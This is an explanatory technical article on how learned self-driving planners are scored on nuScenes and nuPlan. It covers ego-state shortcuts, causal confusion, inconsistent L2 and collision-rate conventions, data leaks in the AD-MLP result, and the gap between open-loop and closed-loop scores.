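# Ego-state shortcuts and open-loop evaluation of learned driving planners

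## How driving planners are trained and scored

A self-driving car's planner is the software that uses sensor data to choose the car's path, usually for the next few seconds. Many research groups now train planners as neural networks on recordings of human driving and rank them by how closely their planned paths match the ones the human drivers took. The car a planner controls is called the ego vehicle, and its speed, acceleration, heading and turning rate make up its ego state. These values alone predict much of where a human driver will be three seconds later. A planner that relies on them can rank well without using the road scene, which is called an ego-state shortcut. In May 2023, a small network with no camera input matched the leading camera-based planners on nuScenes, the dataset most of them were tested on.

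### Learning to drive by imitation

Older driving software divides the work among separately engineered modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an end-to-end planner as one that may still contain modules that detect cars or draw a map, but whose training adjusts them together to improve the final path. The usual inputs are images from cameras around the car, sometimes lidar (laser range measurements) or a map, often the ego state, and a driving command such as "turn left". The planner needs the command because several actions can be correct for the same view of a junction.

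A driving planner most often outputs a short list of waypoints, which are positions on the ground that the car should reach at set future moments. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write them as (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. A separate controller then works out the steering and pedal inputs needed to follow them. Some networks output a steering angle directly instead.

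Most of these planners learn by imitation. Researchers cut recorded drives into moments, and for each moment they store the observation o, the command c and the path r that the driver went on to take. Training then looks for network weights θ that make the sum

Σ distance( F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), rᵢ )

as small as possible, where F is the network and i runs over all the moments. Nobody has to write down rules for giving way or keeping in lane. The price is that the sum measures resemblance to a driver and nothing else. A plan that stops one metre short of where the driver stopped costs as much as a plan that stops one metre beyond, even if the extra metre is on a pedestrian crossing.

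A second difficulty, which the training sum does not measure, is distribution shift. The network learns from situations produced by the expert's driving but has to handle those produced by its own. Suppose it steers very slightly too far to the right. After a second the car is closer to the kerb than the recorded drivers ever came, so the camera delivers a view for which the network has had almost no examples. Its next output is likely to be worse, and the view after that even less familiar. Guan and colleagues describe errors compounding in this way until the car leaves its route or hits something.

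### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation scores a planner on recorded driving. The planner receives a moment from the recording and outputs a path, which a program compares with what the driver did. The planned path does not affect the rest of the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives, nearly always in a simulator, and each action changes what it receives next.

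An example shows the difference between the two ways of scoring. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s. The recorded driver brakes at a steady 2 m/s² and stops after four seconds and 16 m. A deliberately crude planner ignores the pedestrian and extends whatever the car is already doing. If the car is braking, the planner plans to brake to a halt, and otherwise it plans to hold the car's speed.

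Open-loop evaluation tests the planner eight times, once every half second while the car is moving. At the first test the driver has not yet braked, so the planner's path reaches 24 m after three seconds. The driver reached 15 m, so the error is 9 m. At each of the other seven tests the recorded car is already braking, and the plan matches the driver's path. The average error three seconds ahead is therefore about 1.1 m, which looks respectable. In closed-loop evaluation, the car carries out the first plan and holds 8 m/s. Half a second later it is still not braking, so the planner holds the speed again. The car reaches the crossing after two and a half seconds without having slowed down.

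Open-loop testing remains in use despite examples like this one because it is cheap and repeatable and uses real images. Li and colleagues (2024) add in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that recordings contain complex and varied traffic that simulators often cannot reproduce faithfully. How well an open-loop score reflects driving ability remains an open question.

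Codevilla, López and colleagues measured this in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), years before the nuScenes dispute. They trained 45 networks to predict a steering angle from a camera image, the current speed and one of four driving commands, and left throttle and brake to an automated expert. The networks differed in amount of training data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), depth, training loss and several other respects. Each network then drove 25 trips in CARLA, an urban driving simulator with traffic and pedestrians. The researchers correlated the share of trips each network completed with its error on recorded data. They looked mainly at a town and weather absent from training, and at the half of the models that scored better offline.

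With the usual set-up of a single forward camera, undisturbed expert driving and mean squared steering error, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the validation recordings included stretches in which the researchers had injected noise into the controls, so that the expert had to recover. Adding two side cameras raised it to 0.77. A side camera points 30 degrees away from the direction of travel, so its image resembles the view from a car that has gone off course, and the test then covers some situations outside the expert's path.

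Changing the error measure also helped, even with the single camera. Absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight than squared error, correlated at 0.61. Sorting steering into left, straight and right and counting wrong classes gave 0.65. A thresholded relative error, which counts the moments when the mistake exceeds a set fraction of the driver's own steering angle, gave 0.64. Weighting errors by speed or accumulating them over successive steps brought no further gain. Codevilla and colleagues also used the offline measures to choose the best setting for each of six design parameters in two towns. Selecting by thresholded relative error gave the best driver in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 6 for squared error.

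In their table of results, two networks have the same squared error of 0.0066 in the unfamiliar town, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In a separate case study, a network whose prediction errors were similar to a competent network's crashed on every trip, typically by mistiming a turn. Such a mistake lasts only a moment, so it barely changes the average error.

The study's authors acknowledge that almost all of it took place in simulation and that a correlation coefficient is a coarse summary. The weak link between offline results and driving also does not extend to every kind of offline test. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 object detectors in a modular driving system in CARLA and found that all its offline detection measures correlated highly with driving performance, with the best-known nuScenes detection score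 at 0.85. Recordings can be a fair test of perception but a poor test of planning, because a detection score compares the output with what is on the road, whereas an imitation error compares it with what one driver happened to do.

### Causal confusion

The planner at the crossing used the fact that it was braking as a reason to brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that trained networks make this mistake, and that extra information can cause it. In the paper's illustration, a network learns to drive from images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on whenever the driver brakes. An identical network learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but only the network trained on the masked images drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the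 light is on.

A driver's previous action affects the present one and also leaves traces in the present observation, such as a lit brake lamp or a falling speed. These traces therefore correlate with the present action without causing it. The correlation still holds in held-out recordings because the expert is still driving, so testing on them does not reveal the problem. Once the network drives, the lamp depends on the network's own braking, so a network that waits for the lamp before braking will never brake. De Haan and colleagues, who also call this phenomenon causal misidentification, define it as a cloned policy failing because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions.

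They induced it on purpose in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input. In the game Pong, the network with the extra information had the lower error on held-out demonstrations and the lower score in play. For driving, they cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game world of GTA V, where one network received the car's recent positions and another did not:

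| Input | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With own past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The spreads are wide, especially for collisions, but the offline measure consistently gives the opposite result from the driving measures. Such imitators tend to repeat their last action, which later researchers named the copycat problem.

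A shortcut is any cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in the conditions a model is meant for. A photo classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them uses a shortcut. Causal confusion is narrower because it requires an imitator whose own actions change the cue, which rules out the photo classifier, and the 2019 definition also requires a failure. If ego state alone earns a good score on a set of recordings, the test contains a shortcut. It takes separate experiments to show whether a particular camera-based planner takes that shortcut and whether it then drives badly.

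More recordings of the same kind will not generally show which inputs cause the expert's actions. To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then chose among the subsets by intervening, either by asking the expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the network act on different subsets and comparing the rewards.

### nuScenes and its two planning scores

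The *nuScenes* dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, about five and a half hours in total. Two small electric cars each carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around road users and other objects at half-second intervals in the recordings. The dataset also includes detailed maps and the car's own speed, acceleration and steering angle. Researchers usually train on 700 scenes, validate on 150 and test on 150 (*Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

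nuScenes was designed for perception. Caesar and colleagues defined scores for detecting and tracking objects, and they chose scenes for their contents, such as dense junctions, construction sites, rare vehicles and jaywalkers. Planning researchers adopted it because it had nearly everything they needed in one public package. The boxes and maps can train a planner's intermediate modules, and the car's recorded path serves as a planning target that needs no labeling. Researchers also had few alternatives. Hu, Chen and colleagues report in *ST-P3*, a 2022 paper on a camera-based planner of the same name, that the groups behind earlier lidar-based planners had not released their datasets or baselines. Once researchers had adopted nuScenes, they needed results on it to compare each new planner with the previous one.

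Planners conventionally produce a trajectory for the next three seconds, with a waypoint every half second. The scenes come from logs with an average speed of 16 km/h, and a car at that speed covers about 13 m in three seconds.

L2 error is the straight-line distance between a planned position p and the recorded position r at the same moment:

L2 = √( (pₓ − rₓ)² + (p_y − r_y)² )

This example uses three waypoints, one per second, with positions in metres to the right and metres forward. The driver went through (0, 4), (0, 8) and (0, 12). The planner proposed (0, 4.5), (0.6, 8.8) and (1.5, 14). The errors are 0.5 m, 1.0 m and 2.5 m.

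Research groups report these errors in two ways. Some give the error at each moment, which for the example path is 2.5 m at 3 s. Others give the mean of all errors up to that moment, which is 1.33 m at 3 s. Results tables then average the three columns, so the same path scores 1.33 m under the first convention and 0.86 m under the second. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports its comparisons under both, because ST-P3 and a later planner, VAD, follow a different protocol from UniAD.

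To compute the collision rate, a program places a car-sized rectangle at each planned waypoint and checks whether it overlaps the recorded box of any other road user at that moment. Suppose the car in the example is 1.8 m wide and passes a parked van whose near side is 2 m to the right of the driver's line. At the third waypoint, the car's right side would be 2.4 m to the right of that line, 40 cm inside the van. Some papers count this as one colliding waypoint out of three, others as one colliding path out of one. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the plan, so they don't brake or swerve in response to the ego vehicle.

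L2 error and collision rate can rank planners differently. Of the four planners in Hu, Chen and colleagues' table, the one trained only to match the recorded path had the lowest L2 error and the highest collision rate at one, two and three seconds.

### From camera images to a path: ST-P3, UniAD and VAD

ST-P3 takes current and recent images from six cameras, estimates the depth of each part of an image, and uses these estimates to place image features in three-dimensional space. It aligns the past frames with the car's present position and flattens the result into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the surroundings seen from above. From this grid it predicts where vehicles and pedestrians will be over the next two seconds. The planner then generates many physically possible paths from the car's current motion, keeps those that fit the driving command, and scores each one for safety, comfort and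 progress, with an additional score learned from data. It picks the best-scoring path, and a small network then adjusts that path using features from the front camera, mainly to account for traffic lights. Training penalises the system when its final path differs from the recorded one and when a sampled alternative scores better than the human's choice.

UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, also begins with a bird's-eye view, but has more stages between that view and the planned path. One module detects and tracks road users, another maps lanes and crossings, a third forecasts how road users will move, and a fourth predicts which patches of ground will be occupied. The modules pass each other learned vectors, called queries, rather than finished boxes. The planner combines a query representing the ego vehicle with the driving command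 and information from the bird's-eye view, then decodes the result into six waypoints. When the system is in use, an optimisation step moves the waypoints away from ground predicted to be occupied. In one of the paper's comparisons, this step raised the L2 error at one second from 0.44 to 0.54 m but cut the collision rate from 0.30% to 0.13%, so some of the safety came from departing from the human's path. In another comparison, a version with no perception or prediction tasks had an average L2 error of 1.13 m and a collision rate of 0.77%, against 1.00 m and 0.43% for the full system. The extra modules therefore reduced the collision rate proportionally much more than the L2 error.

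*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) keeps the overall design but changes how the system represents the scene. It argues that dense grids take a lot of computation and lose the identity of individual objects. The system instead describes lane lines and road edges as strings of points, and other road users by their predicted motion. A query for the ego vehicle gathers information from both, and a small network turns it, with the driving command, into waypoints. During training, extra penalties discourage paths that come too close to other vehicles, cross the road edge or run against the direction of the lane. Both UniAD and VAD also use ego state, which enters partly through the encoder that builds the bird's-eye view.

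The published nuScenes figures suggested rapid progress:

| Planner | L2 error at 1, 2, 3 s (m) | Collision rate at 1, 2, 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitator | 0.50, 1.25, 2.80 | 0.68, 0.98, 2.76 |
| ST-P3 | 1.33, 2.11, 2.90 | 0.23, 0.62, 1.27 |
| UniAD | 0.48, 0.96, 1.65 | 0.05, 0.17, 0.71 |

The reported gains from ST-P3 to UniAD to VAD are less reliable than they look, because the groups did not all score their planners the same way. Between ST-P3 and UniAD, the average L2 error halved from 2.11 to 1.03 m, and the average collision rate fell from 0.71% to 0.31%. Jiang and colleagues then reported that VAD cut the average collision rate by a further 29.0% and ran 2.5 times as fast. But a 2024 paper that scored all the planners by a single rule reported a three-second collision rate of 0.71% for UniAD, and its stated improvements imply about 0.96% for VAD, which reverses their order.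 Scores for older methods also vary between papers. For one lidar-based planner, the ST-P3 paper lists a one-second collision rate of 0.65%, while the UniAD paper lists 0.06%.

Hu, Chen and colleagues also had ST-P3 drive in CARLA. On long routes it covered 83% of the distance, but its driving score, which reduces that figure for collisions and other infractions, was 11 out of 100. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD, which won the best-paper award at CVPR 2023, a leading computer-vision conference, was validated only in open-loop tests.

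## May 2023: a network without cameras matches camera-based planners on nuScenes

In May 2023, Zhai and colleagues at Baidu tested how much a good planning score on nuScenes depends on perception. They trained an ego-only planner, AD-MLP, which receives the car's own motion and a driving command but no camera images, lidar or map. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD-Base, the larger version of VAD and the strongest camera-based planner in their comparison. VAD-Base had a slightly lower average collision rate, at 0.14% against 0.19% for AD-MLP.

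### The network and its inputs

AD-MLP is a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It takes in 21 numbers:

- 12 for the car's four most recent poses, each made up of two coordinates and a heading
- 6 for its current velocity and acceleration
- 3 for the driving command, with a 1 for whichever of left, straight and right applies and a 0 for the other two

The first layer turns these into 512 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the inputs passed through a simple nonlinear function. A second layer turns the 512 into another 512, and a third reduces them to 18, a position and heading for each of the six waypoints. The three layers have 21 × 512 + 512 × 512 + 512 × 18 = 282,112 connections, and the 1,042 units each add one constant, so the whole planner has about 283,000 weights. At four bytes each, they would take up about 1.1 megabytes. For comparison, *End-to-End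 Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* reports that training UniAD would take a single graphics processor 48 days.

Training minimises an L1 loss, the sum of the absolute differences between the planned values and the recorded ones. If a waypoint lies 0.6 m to the side of the recorded position and 0.8 m beyond it, its position adds 1.4 to the loss, while its L2 error is 1.0 m. The two measures are closely related, so AD-MLP's training objective is almost the same as the benchmark's metric.

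Zhai and colleagues also trained versions with fewer inputs:

| Inputs | Average L2 error (m) |
|---|---|
| Past path only | 0.97 |
| Past path and acceleration | 0.49 |
| Past path, acceleration and velocity | 0.35 |
| Past path, acceleration, velocity and command | 0.29 |

Acceleration matters because its effect on position grows with the square of time. A car that speeds up at 0.5 m/s² is 0.25 m ahead of its constant-speed position after one second and 2.25 m ahead after three. The past poses already give a rough speed and acceleration, so the gain from each input depends on which ones the network already had, and the table does not rank the inputs by usefulness.

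The third version of AD-MLP, which does not yet receive route information, has an error of 0.35 m, about level with VAD-Base at 0.37 m. That VAD-Base result comes from a version that feeds ego state directly into the planner. Without that input to the planner, VAD-Base's error is 0.72 m by the same averaging. AD-MLP therefore matched a system that had both cameras and ego state.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the result largely to how much of the recorded driving is straight ahead. Nearly 70% of the headings in the recordings are within 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, of straight ahead. Of the 6,019 validation samples, 5,309 have the driving command "go straight", 301 "turn left" and 409 "turn right". On a straight road with steady traffic, the driver usually continued the car's present motion.

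### Two ways of averaging the error

The errors for UniAD and AD-MLP in Zhai and colleagues' table are not comparable, although UniAD's, at 1.03 m, looks three and a half times as large. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), a study of planner designs that also audited the nuScenes scoring code, showed that AD-MLP's errors are averaged over time, like VAD's, and UniAD's are not.

Weng and colleagues ran VAD under both conventions, so the effect is visible on a single set of plans:

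| VAD's L2 error (m) | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that moment | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 1.53 | 1.98 |
| Mean up to that moment | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.05 |

VAD's overall score, the average of the one-, two- and three-second columns, is 1.22 m in the first row and 0.72 m in the second.

Averaging over time also weights the score toward the earliest waypoints. Those at 0.5 and 1 s enter all three averaged columns and carry 61% of the weight in the final figure, while those at 2.5 and 3 s carry 11%. Ego state predicts the early part of the plan best, because in the first second a car can hardly depart from the path set by its speed and turning rate.

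Three groups have calculated UniAD's error with averaging over time. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* gives 0.69 m. Weng and colleagues got 0.76 m from a copy they retrained after fixing a bug. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, got 0.66 m from the officially released model, which performs better than the one in UniAD's paper. AD-MLP's lead over UniAD therefore shrinks from 0.74 m to between 0.37 and 0.47 m. Access to ego state accounts for part of the remaining lead, since UniAD's error falls to 0.46 m when its planner receives ego state directly. Zhai and colleagues base their claim of an error reduction of about 20% on the comparison with VAD-Base, which does not change because it uses the same averaging rule for both models.

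The same problem has the opposite effect on the comparison with the older planner ST-P3. Its published 2.11 m is an average over time and would be 3.28 m by UniAD's rule, so UniAD improved on ST-P3 by more than the published figures suggest. But neither ST-P3 figure is fully reliable, because ST-P3's code took the "future" positions from a different scene for samples near the end of a recording (Li et al., 2024, supplement).

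Later papers often report results under both conventions, with the headings "ST-P3 metrics" and "UniAD metrics". *GPT-Driver* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3.5 to write waypoints as text, and its planner scores 0.44 m under one convention and 0.84 m under the other. Papers still reported both in 2026. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (Yang et al., 2026) lists UniAD at 0.69 and 1.03 m, and the planner in *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) has a three-second error of 0.52 or 0.98 m, depending on the convention.

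Mistakes also persist in newer papers such as *MindDriver* (2026), which lists errors of 0.46 and 1.03 m for UniAD under "UniAD metrics". Both rows match results that Li and colleagues averaged over time. The second matches a weaker version of UniAD from which they had removed ego state, and its average error happens to equal the 1.03 m that UniAD's own paper reports under the UniAD metrics.

### Which moments count, and a leak in the data

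Zhai and colleagues scored AD-MLP on 4,819 of the 6,019 validation samples. The last six samples of each of the 150 scenes lack a full three seconds of recorded future, and dropping them leaves 5,119. AD-MLP's evaluation also skips the first two samples of every scene, which removes another 300.

Those opening samples are hard for camera-based planners, which use earlier images and have none at the start of a recording. UniAD's and VAD's published scores include these samples. When Weng and colleagues removed the noisy first frame, VAD's error fell by about 15% and UniAD's by about 12%. A 15% reduction would lower VAD-Base's error from 0.37 m to roughly 0.31 m and almost eliminate AD-MLP's lead. This estimate is rough because Weng and colleagues measured the effect on a version of VAD without ego state in its planner.

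Weng and colleagues found a more serious fault in the public AD-MLP model and its data file, which leaked ground truth (the recorded answers) into training. They rebuilt the network in their own framework and scored it alongside UniAD and VAD under the same rules. In the table below, "turns and lane changes" covers the 686 samples with a command other than to keep going forward.

| Samples | Planner | L2 at 1 s (m) | L2 at 3 s (m) | Mean L2 over six waypoints (m) | Mean collision rate (%) |
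|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | UniAD | 0.48 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| All | VAD | 0.41 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| All | AD-MLP, rebuilt | 0.23 | 1.18 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Turns and lane changes | UniAD | 0.47 | 1.92 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Turns and lane changes | VAD | 0.53 | 2.07 | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Turns and lane changes | AD-MLP, rebuilt | 0.33 | 2.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

On the full validation set, the network without cameras still has the lowest L2 error, and now also the lowest collision rate. The central finding therefore holds despite the leak, but the claimed 20% advantage over VAD-Base is much less certain. The rebuilt network's mean error over three seconds is 0.56 m, compared with a published 0.60 m for VAD-Base with ego state in its planner. Because the sample rules also differ, it is safer to describe the two as about equal.

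On samples with turns and lane changes, however, AD-MLP is well ahead after one second, but UniAD has overtaken it by three seconds. The gap in collisions is wider. At the three-second waypoint, 3.62% of AD-MLP's plans (about 25) overlap another road user, against 0.73% for UniAD and 0.87% for VAD (five or six each). Across the full validation set, AD-MLP also leaves the road more often, at 1.21% compared with 0.91% for UniAD and 1.03% for VAD. AD-MLP cannot detect a kerb or a parked car, and this hurts its results on turns and lane changes. Those samples make up only about a ninth of the validation set, too few to pull down its average.

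### The driving command comes from the recorded future

nuScenes has no navigation instructions, so planning researchers derive the driving command from the path the human went on to take. If the car moves more than 2 m to one side within the next three seconds, the command is a turn in that direction. Otherwise it is "go straight".

A real navigation system would tell the driver that the route turns left at the next junction. This command also reveals the timing, because it switches to "turn left" only when the sideways movement is less than three seconds away. It can also reflect moves that have nothing to do with the route. If the driver swings 2.5 m to the left around a parked lorry on a straight road, the command becomes "turn left", and a planner can use that warning without detecting the lorry. "Go straight" is informative too, because it means the car will stay within 2 m of its present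 line.

The leak is partial, and the command is nearly useless by itself because it gives a direction but no speed, which ego state supplies. Weng and colleagues tested a planner that received only the command, and its mean error was 4.66 m. Li and colleagues measured a similar error, 4.33 m, when they blanked the images in a version of VAD that had no ego state.

Adding the command cut AD-MLP's error from 0.35 to 0.29 m. The leak therefore accounts for some of the margin over VAD-Base, but AD-MLP matches VAD-Base even without the command. UniAD and VAD also receive the command, but in principle they gain less from it because their cameras can show a junction or an obstacle, while an ego-only planner has no other sign that a turn is about to begin.

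### Collisions that never happened

According to Zhai and colleagues, the gap in collision rate between AD-MLP and VAD-Base amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819. That gap is too small to distinguish the two planners, and many of the collisions counted were not genuine.

The usual code checks for collisions by dividing the ground into squares 0.5 m wide and marking each square that a vehicle occupies. Two cars waiting 30 cm apart at a red light can occupy the same square, which the code counts as a collision. Zhai and colleagues found that about 2% of the human drivers' paths register as collisions on this grid, although none of those drivers hit anything.

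Weng and colleagues found lower collision rates for the human paths, 0.96% under VAD's rules and 0.36% under UniAD's, but these are higher than the planners' published rates. Planners can appear safer than the humans they imitate because the code leaves out any frame in which the human path counts as a collision. The test therefore drops some of the moments when the car is closest to others.

A second error is that the code keeps the ego vehicle's rectangle pointing in its original direction while the vehicle turns, which can create false collisions and hide real ones. In Weng and colleagues' tests, turning the rectangle with the car lowered the human drivers' collision rate from 0.38% to 0.32%, and shrinking the squares to 0.1 m brought it to zero. The two corrections lowered UniAD's rate from 0.20% to 0.08%. It then rose to 0.40% when they added pedestrians, whom UniAD's rules had left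 out. These scoring choices changed UniAD's collision rate by far more than the 0.05 percentage points between AD-MLP and VAD-Base.

### What Zhai and colleagues concluded

Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP an "impractical toy" and concluded that researchers need to rethink open-loop evaluation on nuScenes. Their experiment shows that the benchmark contains a shortcut, but not whether VAD or UniAD use it.

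Other groups have also found that a planner can score well on nuScenes from vehicle state alone. *TAD-E2E* (2025), which introduces a larger driving dataset, reports this result from its own experiments and treats it as a sign of problems in the data. Li and colleagues objected that AD-MLP's past positions come from a human driver and not from the planner, but their Ego-MLP, which omits those positions, still had an average error of 0.35 m.

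Researchers agree less on what to do about the test. Weng and colleagues consider open-loop evaluation "still very informative" once it includes road-keeping and a separate score for turns. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* also attributes the problem to the mix of samples and the choice of measures, and reports that UniAD's error rises from 0.98 m on straight samples to 1.48 m on left turns. Both positions fit the results on turns and lane changes, where AD-MLP's weakness shows. It remains unclear how well even a repaired score would predict driving. AD-MLP had a success rate of only 1% when *DriveE2E* (2025) had it control a simulated car.

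## June 2023: open-loop and closed-loop scores diverge on nuPlan

AD-MLP matched camera-based planners on nuScenes, but that dataset has no simulator, so nobody could test the network in closed loop there. A month later, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested a similar network in both open and closed loop on nuPlan, a much larger benchmark that comes with a simulator. The network received the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route, but nothing about other road users. Its open-loop score of 86 out of 100 beat every existing planner in the comparison, but its closed-loop scores were only 50 and 54. A planner made of hand-written rules scored 42 in open loop and more than 90 in closed loop.

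### The nuPlan data and simulator

Several researchers who made nuScenes proposed the new benchmark in *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021). They argued that distance from a recorded path is a poor measure of planning. A driver can often merge now or a few seconds later, and the measure penalises the option the recorded driver did not take.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the finished nuPlan dataset contains 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Papers usually round this to 1,300 hours, which is more than 200 times the length of nuScenes.

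The simulator gives planners in the main nuPlan tests a detailed map, the route, traffic-light states and a box for every road user, rather than images. An automatic labeling system computed the boxes after the drives, using later lidar scans as well as earlier ones, so they are much more accurate than a car's live detections. A crash in nuPlan is therefore nearly always a planning failure. The traffic-light states are less reliable. The system infers them from how vehicles move, and its accuracy was only 68.7% on about 1,000 hand-labeled frames.

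Each simulation starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds. Every tenth of a second, the planner receives the last two seconds of observations and returns a path for the next eight. In closed-loop mode, a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car. In the non-reactive variant of this mode, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive variant, the simulator controls the other vehicles, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

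The organisers sorted the data into 73 types of situation and used 14 of them for a public competition. These included lane changes, the start of a left or right turn, and waiting for a pedestrian to cross. Dauner and colleagues took up to 100 examples of each of these 14 types from the validation data, 1,118 in total. This set, known as Val14, became a standard test. It has a much smaller share of simple straight driving than nuScenes.

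### How nuPlan calculates its scores

The open-loop score (OLS) compares the planned path with the human driver's at three, five and eight seconds. It combines the average and final errors in position and heading. Each error is scored linearly, from 1 for no error to 0 at 8 m for position or 0.8 radians for heading, and heading counts twice as much as position. A plan counts as a miss if it strays more than 6 m from the human path within three seconds, 8 m within five or 16 m within eight. If more than 30% of the plans in a scenario are misses, the scenario scores zero.

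The closed-loop score (CLS) does not measure the distance from the human path. It multiplies several pass-or-fail checks by a weighted average:

CLS = 100 × (collision × road × direction × progress check) × (5·TTC + 5·progress + 4·speed limit + 2·comfort) / 16

The first bracket becomes zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the road, drives more than 6 m against the traffic, or covers less than 20% of the human's distance. Hitting one traffic cone or similar object halves the score. In the second bracket, TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car always stays at least 0.95 seconds from a collision at current speeds and headings, and 0 otherwise. Progress is the share of the human's distance that the car covers. CLS-NR is the score with non-reactive traffic, and CLS-R is the score with reactive traffic.

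The formula penalizes slow driving only lightly. A car that covers a quarter of the human's distance scores (5 + 1.25 + 4 + 2) / 16, or 77 out of 100, if it makes no other mistake. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving. The pass-or-fail terms also hide some changes in quality. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared a planner before and after reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward. The planner's CLS-NR rose by 3.4 points and its CLS-R by 6.7. Its peak jerk, the sharpest change in acceleration, also rose, but the comfort term barely changed.

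### The Intelligent Driver Model

nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It is also the basis of a simple planner, which follows the centre line of the route and lets the formula set the speed:

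dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)² ]

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The driver's desired gap, s*, is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in a following time T, and an allowance for closing speed. The constants a and b are the acceleration and braking the driver is comfortable with, and δ controls how the acceleration decreases as the car nears v₀.

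Dauner and colleagues set a = 1 m/s², b = 3 m/s², T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 1 m and δ = 4. With these values, a car travelling at 8 m/s in a 10 m/s zone, 20 m behind a vehicle doing 6 m/s, has a desired gap of 1 + 12 + 16/3.46 = 17.6 m. Its acceleration is 1 − 0.8⁴ − (17.6/20)² = 1 − 0.41 − 0.78 = −0.19 m/s², so it slows gently, to 7.98 m/s after a tenth of a second. At a gap of 12 m it would brake at 1.57 m/s², and on an empty road it would speed up at 0.59 m/s². The planner treats a red light as a stationary vehicle.

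The crude planner at the pedestrian crossing braked only if it was already braking. IDM also uses the car's own speed, but it brakes in response to the gap ahead.

### PDM-Open, PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid

Dauner and colleagues built three planners under the name PDM, for Predictive Driver Model.

**PDM-Open** is a small network with much the same design and training as AD-MLP. It receives the car's positions, velocities and accelerations over the last two seconds, sampled five times a second, and the centre line of the next 120 m of the route as points one metre apart. It has no input for other vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights. It outputs a path for the next eight seconds.

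**PDM-Closed** has no trained parts. It makes 15 proposals by combining three sideways positions (on the centre line or 1 m to either side) with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. IDM sets the speed along each proposal. The planner then predicts where nearby road users will be, simulates each proposal for four seconds with a copy of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model, and scores the results. It returns the best proposal, extended to eight seconds, or an emergency stop if that proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds.

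The scoring step uses the same checks and weights as CLS, but omits the speed-limit term, which the proposals already satisfy, and the 20% progress check, which requires knowing the human's drive. NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, reused this idea to score other planners.

**PDM-Hybrid** passes PDM-Closed's path to a second small network, along with the inputs of PDM-Open. This network learns how far to shift each waypoint to match the human driver's path more closely. The planner applies the shifts only to waypoints more than two seconds ahead.

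On Val14, the planners scored as follows:

| Planner | How it works | CLS-R | CLS-NR | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules and simulation | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation, from a picture of the scene seen from above | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation, from a graph of lanes | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation, from ego history and centre line | 54 | 50 | 86 |
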